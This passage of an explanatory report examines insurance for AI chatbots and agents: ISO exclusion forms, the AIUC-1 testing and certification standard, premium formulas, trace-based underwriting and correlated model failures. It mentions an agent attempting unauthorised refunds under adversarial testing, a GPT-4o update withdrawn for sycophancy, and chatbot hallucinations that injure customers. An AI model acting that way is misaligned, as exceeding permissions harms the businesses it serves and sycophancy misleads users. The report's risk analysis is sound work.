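If the insurer had attached CG 40 48 instead, the retailer would pay the same as under the silent policy, because that form does not exclude bodily injury.

If the customer's lawyer also claims that the retailer sold the limescale remover without a proper warning label, part of the lawsuit has nothing to do with AI. Under CG 40 47, the insurer might then have to pay the $100,000 in legal costs, though it could still refuse to pay the damages if the court blamed the chatbot.

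### The insurers' reasons and the objections

Insurers base premiums on past losses, and they have few AI losses to work from. CSIS notes that false AI output and related failures have cost from 812 Canadian dollars, in Air Canada's case, to $1.5 billion, in Anthropic's copyright settlement. The range is a little misleading because the settlement had nothing to do with wrong answers, but even without it an insurer would struggle to name a typical loss. One AI error can also lead to many claims, as in Lyons's example of a badly calibrated inspection system that passes an entire defective production run.

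Lam adds that without exclusions, underwriters might refuse to insure a customer at all. For a retailer whose main risks are falls and faulty goods, a policy that excludes AI is better than no policy.

Companies may lose this cover without noticing. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally says that many already have. Her company sells AI risk evidence to underwriters, so she has a commercial interest in the problem, but she also cautions that insurers don't always apply the exclusions they file. ISO's *Exclusion* (2025), the text of CG 35 08, opens with a warning in capitals that it changes the policy, but a small business may receive that page in a thick bundle of renewal papers.

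Replacing the excluded coverage is also difficult. When ISO excluded cyber losses, companies could already buy separate cyber insurance. For AI, Trades Coverage found no replacement among "admitted" products, those sold by state-licensed insurers, leaving companies with only the small specialist market.

A more basic objection is that the exclusions treat careful and careless deployers alike. A retailer whose chatbot injures one customer per ten million answers loses the same cover as one whose chatbot injures a hundred. The careful retailer still has fewer injuries to pay for, but it can't use its test results to get better insurance.

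Insurers could reply that they can't tell the two apart, and some evidence supports this. Kenneally examined 357 publicly reported AI incidents and judged that standard cybersecurity controls would not have helped in 329 of them (92%). An insurer that asks about passwords and software updates therefore learns very little about whether a chatbot's advice is safe. This is a good reason to ask different questions, as the specialist insurers do, but a weaker reason to exclude everybody.

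### Disputes in court

No court appears to have ruled on one of these AI exclusions, and Lyons, writing in December 2026, treats the disputes as still to come. The closest ruling is from a Delaware court, which decided that Meta's insurers didn't have to defend the company against lawsuits over social media addiction, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Loses Insurance for Defense in Major Social Media Addiction Litigation* (2026). The court applied California law and compared the complaints with the policies' wording, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell.

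Meta had deliberately designed its products to maximise engagement, so the court held that the resulting harm was not an accident. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg criticises this reasoning because most courts accept that a deliberate act can have an accidental result. The ruling covered only the insurers' duty to defend Meta, not their duty to pay any judgment against it.

An insurer could try the same argument against the hardware retailer even under a silent policy. The retailer chose to launch a chatbot that it knew would sometimes be wrong, and this knowledge is proved by the same test results that would help it show reasonable care in a negligence case. The retailer could answer, with good reason, that a delivery company knows some of its vans will crash, and the crashes are still accidents. The lawsuits against Meta also alleged harm from features that worked as intended, whereas the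 chatbot's advice was a malfunction.

### What an exclusion does to the threshold

Suppose the retailer's chatbot gives a million answers a year and saves it $300,000 in staff costs. If each injury costs $400,000 in total, as in the example above, the retailer can work out how many injuries a year would cancel the savings. The last column uses the rule of three to show how many answers without an injury the retailer would need to be 95% confident that the true injury rate is below that break-even rate.

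| Policy | Retailer's cost per injury | Break-even injuries per million answers | Answers needed without an injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | $50,000 | 6 | 500,000 |
| $25,000 sublimit | $375,000 | 0.8 | 3.75 million |
| Exclusion | $400,000 | 0.75 | 4 million |

The exclusion cuts the break-even rate to an eighth, and the sublimit has almost the same effect. This is partly an argument for exclusions, because at six injuries a year the silent policy's insurer would pay $2.1 million for a risk it never priced. It would surely raise the premium or refuse to renew.

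A sensible retailer would stay well below an average of 0.75 injuries a year. That rate gives it about a 53% chance of at least one injury in a year, and one injury costs more than the chatbot saves. If 20 customers followed the same bad advice, the retailer would owe $8 million. It also can't realistically test four million answers, which would take more than 330,000 hours at five minutes each. It would do better to block questions about mixing chemicals and send them to staff.

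The incentive is weaker for a small company that could go bankrupt. A shop with $100,000 in assets can't lose more than that, however many people its chatbot injures, and without insurance the injured customers bear the remaining losses.

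## AIUC-1: insurance tied to testing and certification of AI agents

Insurers that exclude generative AI often can't tell a careful deployer from a careless one. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a US startup, tries to solve this with AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. AIUC tests an agent and certifies it if it passes. An insurer can then use the results to decide whether to cover the agent and at what price.

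### What the standard requires

AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a July 2026 filing to an international body of financial regulators, reproduces the standard. The current release has 51 requirements in six areas:

| Area | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Keep one customer's data from reaching another |
| Security | 10 | Test whether attackers can manipulate the agent |
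| Safety | 12 | Test for harmful answers every three months |
| Reliability | 4 | Prevent hallucinations and unauthorised actions |
| Accountability | 15 | Keep logs and plan for failures |
| Society | 2 | Prevent misuse for cyberattacks or weapons |

Three of the requirements deal with hallucination. The company must have safeguards against it, such as checking answers against source documents, citing sources or labelling uncertain answers. It must have outside experts test for hallucination at least every three months. It also needs a plan for hallucinations that cost customers substantial sums, which implies that some will get past the safeguards.

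The safeguards and the tests require different evidence. According to Prediction Guard's vendor guide, *AI grounding verification*, a company can show that it checks answers against sources by producing the relevant code or configuration. This shows that the check exists, but not how many errors it catches. For the quarterly tests, the company needs a report of the results, according to myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing for hallucinations*.

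Accredited outside auditors, such as BSI, assess the company's controls. AIUC runs the technical tests itself and issues the certificate. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from a certified chatbot vendor, estimates that the process takes 4 to 10 weeks. The certificate lasts 12 months.

### What counts as passing

The hallucination testing requirement doesn't set a maximum hallucination rate. Trout and colleagues report that an agent has to meet benchmarks in the quarterly tests, but their comparison of standards doesn't give the values. AIUC writes the standard and runs the tests, so it presumably chooses the pass marks too. A buyer should ask for the test report and check it for the pass mark, the number of tests and the kinds of questions they covered.

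The show notes for the podcast episode *AIUC-1*, with guests from AIUC and one of its auditors, describe the tests as thousands of pass-or-fail adversarial scans. AgentInsured, an anonymous website, puts the number above 5,000. By the rule of three, 5,000 clean tests of one kind of failure would rule out a failure rate above 0.06%. If only 100 of them concerned refund policies, the bound for refund answers would be 3%. Because adversarial tests imitate attackers, they may be a poor measure of how often ordinary customers get wrong answers.

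Other standards don't set a pass mark at all. ISO 42001 comes from the International Organization for Standardization, which has no connection with the Insurance Services Office that drafted the exclusion forms. Trout and colleagues compare it with NIST's risk framework, AIUC-1 and STAR for AI, a standard from the Cloud Security Alliance:

| | Hallucination | Reliability testing | Pass mark | Revised |
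|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 42001 | Not mentioned | Required | None | Probably every five years |
| NIST framework | Named as a risk, with suggested safeguards | Recommended | None | Every few years |
| STAR for AI | Only a general check on outputs | Required | None | Unknown |
| AIUC-1 | Dedicated requirements | Required every quarter | Yes | Every quarter |

A company could therefore follow ISO 42001 with a chatbot that is wrong 20% of the time, as long as the company defined and documented its own tests. The advantage is that ISO 42001 can apply to almost any AI system. A single pass mark would be too strict for a tool that suggests slogans and too lax for one that gives medical advice.

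### ElevenLabs' voice agents

ElevenLabs sells voice agents that other companies use to answer calls. In February 2026, it became the first policyholder with insurance backed by AIUC-1, according to AgentCertified, another anonymous site. ElevenLabs says the standard covers leaks of personal data, attempts to manipulate the agent, unauthorised actions and harmful answers, among other risks. ElevenLabs' test scores and its policy's wording and limit don't appear to be public, so outsiders can't tell what failure rate the insurer accepted, or whether the policy would pay for a wrong answer about a refund.

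The vendor, ElevenLabs, holds the policy. A retailer that uses the voice agents supplies its own instructions, documents and permissions, any of which can cause errors that the vendor's tests didn't cover. AIUC warns that a provider's certificate doesn't show that a particular use is properly configured. The retailer should ask whether the policy insures it directly. If it doesn't, the retailer would have to claim against ElevenLabs, and their contract may limit how much it can recover.

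AIUC's filing gives a hypothetical example of an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund. The company lets the agent use only approved tools, limits the size or number of transactions, keeps records and may require human approval. A tester then tries to make the agent break these rules. Such limits can be more useful than a low error rate. If the agent needs approval to refund more than $200, the company can't lose more than that on any single unauthorised refund. But a transaction limit wouldn't have helped Air Canada, because its chatbot described the refund policy wrongly and didn't make any payments.

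### AIUC's financial interest

Trout and colleagues argue that insurance makes testing more trustworthy because an insurer has to pay for the consequences of approving a bad system, while an ordinary auditor has little to lose. The podcast's show notes similarly say that the tester has "skin in the game".

How far this applies to AIUC depends on how it earns money. *AIUC-1 Explained*, a blog post by the security vendor Mindgard, reports that AIUC earns commission on policies that another insurer carries, and that critics object to one company having a role in both certification and insurance. A commission rewards AIUC for selling policies, while the other insurer pays the claims. AIUC would still suffer if heavy losses drove that insurer away, but this is a weaker incentive than paying the claims itself.

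In its filing, AIUC discloses its commercial interest. It also warns that relying on a few testing companies or methods can create "correlated false confidence", which would be a particular problem if many insurers adopted AIUC-1.

### Test scores in place of missing loss data

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes using test results to price insurance until insurers have enough claims data. Its lead author, Cristian Trout, and three of his co-authors work for AIUC. The others come from insurers, universities, AI companies and elsewhere. The paper discloses this conflict of interest and acknowledges that AIUC-1 is more burdensome than the alternatives and changes often.

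Its pricing formula is

premium = severity × probability × exposure × system factor × sector factor × accumulation factor ÷ (1 − profit margin).

Severity is the cost of an incident. The insurer can estimate it from similar incidents that didn't involve AI, such as bad financial advice from an employee, and from red teaming, which shows how much damage an attacker could make the agent do. The insurer can estimate probability from tests of the agent on realistic tasks. Exposure is how much the customer uses the agent, ideally measured in model calls rather than company revenue. The other factors adjust for the agent's safeguards, the industry, and the chance that many customers file claims at once.

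Suppose a voice agent handles 200,000 calls a year, and in tests 0.1% of calls contain an error that would cost $100. The expected loss is $20,000. The insurer multiplies this by 0.8 for good safeguards, 1.5 for a risky industry and 1.25 for accumulation, which gives $30,000. With a profit margin of 20%, the premium is $37,500.

The main advantage of the test is that it measures this agent as it is now, while claims data average over many systems and may describe models no longer in use. But a test produces only a few failures. If the 0.1% came from three errors in 3,000 calls, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.02% to 0.29%, and the premium from about $8,000 to $110,000. Also, not every error leads to a claim.

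Trout and colleagues cite nuclear power as evidence that insurers can price a new risk with little data. Early nuclear insurers estimated one serious incident per 400 reactor-years, while a government report estimated one per 20,000. The insurers' estimate turned out to be the right order of magnitude. The precedent is encouraging, but those insurers had engineers inspecting a small number of plants, and nuclear plants change much more slowly than AI agents.

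### From an agent's log to a premium

A more detailed method, "trace-economic underwriting", uses the record of what an agent did on a task, called a trace. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, calculate a premium from it in six steps:

1. Sort each action into a class, such as reading, writing, sending a message, moving money or deleting.
2. Give each action a risk score, r = α × (w₁σ(β) + w₂γ + w₃δ + w₄ε). Here α is how irreversible the action is, β how much it could affect, γ how uncertain the agent is, δ when the action happens, and ε how clearly the log would show that the agent caused the loss. The weights w depend on the industry, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1.
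3. Combine the scores into R, which is 60% the average score and 40% the average of the riskiest actions.
4. Convert R into a probability of failure, p = σ(6R − 3).
5. Multiply p by the likely claim, after allowing for the deductible, the policy limit and any doubt about the cause.
6. Add a charge for unusually bad outcomes and for administration.

Because α multiplies everything else, reading a file always scores zero, while a permanent deletion has the maximum α of 1.

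In the paper's worked example, a coding agent fixes how a program reads dates and then updates a live customer database. It takes ten actions, but only two of them change anything, and the database update carries most of the risk:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Score of the database update | 0.621 |
| Average score of the ten actions | 0.070 |
| Combined risk, R | 0.290 |
| Probability of failure | 22.1% |
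| Expected loss, with $29,200 at stake | $6,453 |
| Average loss in the worst 5% of cases | about $18,327 |
| Premium | $12,324 |

The premium is 1.05 times the expected loss, plus 0.3 times the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, plus $50.

These estimates depend heavily on small modelling choices. The example counts only the database update among the riskiest actions, but the paper's general loss model averages the riskiest fifth, which would be two of the ten actions. Averaging both would reduce the probability of failure to about 13% and the expected loss to about $3,800. Under the paper's suggested rule, the agent stops before an irreversible action if the probability of failure exceeds 15%, so it would stop under the first calculation but continue under the second.

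Paying $12,324 to insure a $29,200 risk is also a poor deal if a person can check the update first. In the paper's simulations, a review costs a typical software company $80. If it prevented even a tenth of the expected loss, it would save about $645. The method therefore also calculates when a review is worth its cost, and insurance covers the remaining risk.

### How well the method works

Xu and colleagues first tested the pricing on 25,000 simulated tasks. When every customer of a product was charged the same premium, it differed from the expected loss by $17,700 on average. Using traces to set the premium reduced the error to $569. Under the single premium, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, so they would tend to leave, and the insurer would keep the riskiest customers.

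They then applied the method to 1,000 real traces from coding agents, with estimated losses attached. The goal was to reduce the average loss in the worst 5% of cases:

| Rule for intervening | Tasks affected | Average loss in the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Whenever the agent uses a dangerous tool | 25.7% | $5,018 |
| When a panel of AI reviewers recommends it | 51.3% | about $3,100 |
| When the expected saving exceeds the cost | 18.8% | $3,069 |

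The pricing result is less impressive than it looks because the simulation uses the same hidden probability to generate both the agent's risky actions and the loss, so the actions are bound to predict the loss well. On 5,000 real coding traces, the risk score ranked a failed task above a successful one only about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The dollar amounts are also estimates based on public incidents, not insurance claims. An expert left 295 of 300 suggested labels unchanged, but seeing the suggestions first may have made the expert more inclined to accept them. Xu and colleagues describe the results as evidence about which policies work better, not as final insurance rates. Even in their simulations, premiums with the 0.3 loading from the database example covered claims and costs only 23.8% of the time. A loading of 1.0 raised this to 79.8%, but fewer customers bought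 the insurance.

The method suits agents that take actions within a defined role, such as updating databases. It is less suitable for a chatbot that answers questions, because correct and wrong answers are both messages and could get the same score. An insurer would still have to test whether the answers were true.

### When one model fails for many customers

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for over 80% of the market for models that businesses build on, according to Trout and colleagues. One faulty update could therefore cause losses for thousands of policyholders at once. In 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update after a week because it had made the model sycophantic. Companies can reduce this risk by keeping a second provider's model ready, as many developers do.

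Insurers normally reduce uncertainty by covering many customers, but this doesn't work if they all fail together. Suppose that in a normal year the average claim per customer is $10,000, and that a shared failure, which has a 1% chance of happening each year, raises it to $1 million. The expected claim is $19,900. As the number of customers grows, the standard deviation of the average claim approaches

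√(q(1 − q)) × (shared-failure claim − normal claim),

where q is the chance of a shared failure. That is about $98,500, nearly five times the expected claim, and signing up more customers can't reduce it further.

Trout and colleagues therefore recommend that, for now, insurers exclude losses from failures of the underlying model, including hallucinations. A deployer would still be covered for errors in its own part of the system, such as an outdated document, a badly written instruction or excessive permissions.

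A policy that excludes the model's own errors covers very little for a company whose main risk is those errors. Suppose a retailer's chatbot gives 100 costly wrong answers a year. In 40 cases, the retailer's documents were out of date or the system retrieved the wrong one, and in 60 the model misread the correct document. The policy would cover at most the 40. The retailer would probably have to pay for the other 60 itself, because model vendors' standard contracts disclaim accuracy.

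The exclusion would also be hard to apply. Trout and colleagues suggest that the insurer rerun the question on the bare model and check the deployer's instructions, training data and retrieved documents. But a model can answer the same question differently each time, and the vendor may have replaced it since. Without detailed logs, the retailer and its insurer could easily dispute each of the 100 answers.

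A narrower exclusion would make more sense for deployers. The insurer is in danger from failures that affect many customers at once, so it could exclude or limit coverage for those and still cover isolated hallucinations. The insurer would then have to define which failures count as shared across customers.

The policy also has to define what counts as a single loss. Suppose one bad dataset leads a chatbot to mislead 200 people, who lose $10,000 each, and the policy has a $10,000 deductible and a $1 million limit per loss. The insurer pays $1 million if the 200 errors count as one loss, but nothing if they count as 200 losses, because none of them exceeds the deductible.

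### Whether certification lowers losses

Property insurers helped found Underwriters Laboratories (UL) in 1894 to deal with fires caused by electrical equipment. UL wrote standards and tested products, and its mark became an informal condition of insurance. Building codes later required certified products. In 1996, for example, UL introduced a standard for devices that cut the power when they detect dangerous sparking, and the US electrical code began requiring them in 1999. Home fires involving electrical failure fell from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019.

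Trout and colleagues use this history to argue that standards save lives. UL's standards probably prevented fires, but these figures don't separate their effect from that of better wiring, other safety rules or the legal requirement. Certified appliances also change little after they leave the factory, whereas an AI agent can change the day after its quarterly test. If the agent handles 10,000 calls a day, it could take about 900,000 before the next test.

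Cyber insurance is a closer comparison, and its record is mixed. For years, insurers relied on annual questionnaires that were soon out of date, and they were slow to require basic protections such as a second login step. Trout and colleagues note that the best-performing quarter of large cyber insurers paid out a much smaller share of their premiums in claims than the market average. They credit accurate pricing and better selection and monitoring of customers. But this group has low claims by definition, and some of its members may just have been lucky.

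A German survey provides somewhat better evidence. Cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years at insured businesses, compared with 250% across the economy, but companies that buy insurance may already have been more careful.

There is even less evidence for AI agents. AIUC estimates that reported incidents doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while usage grew by 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the period. Trout and colleagues caution that the data are too noisy for strong conclusions. The estimate covers AI in general, and most of the period was before AIUC-1 existed, so it can't show that certification works.

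A direct test would compare claims from certified and uncertified companies. If 2% of uncertified companies and 1% of certified ones made a claim each year, an insurer would need about 2,300 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year. The insurer would also have to account for the fact that careful companies may be more likely to seek certification. An easier first step would be to check whether the agents that score worst in the quarterly tests later cause the most claims. If they do, insurers could use the scores to set premiums even if certification did not prevent any claims.
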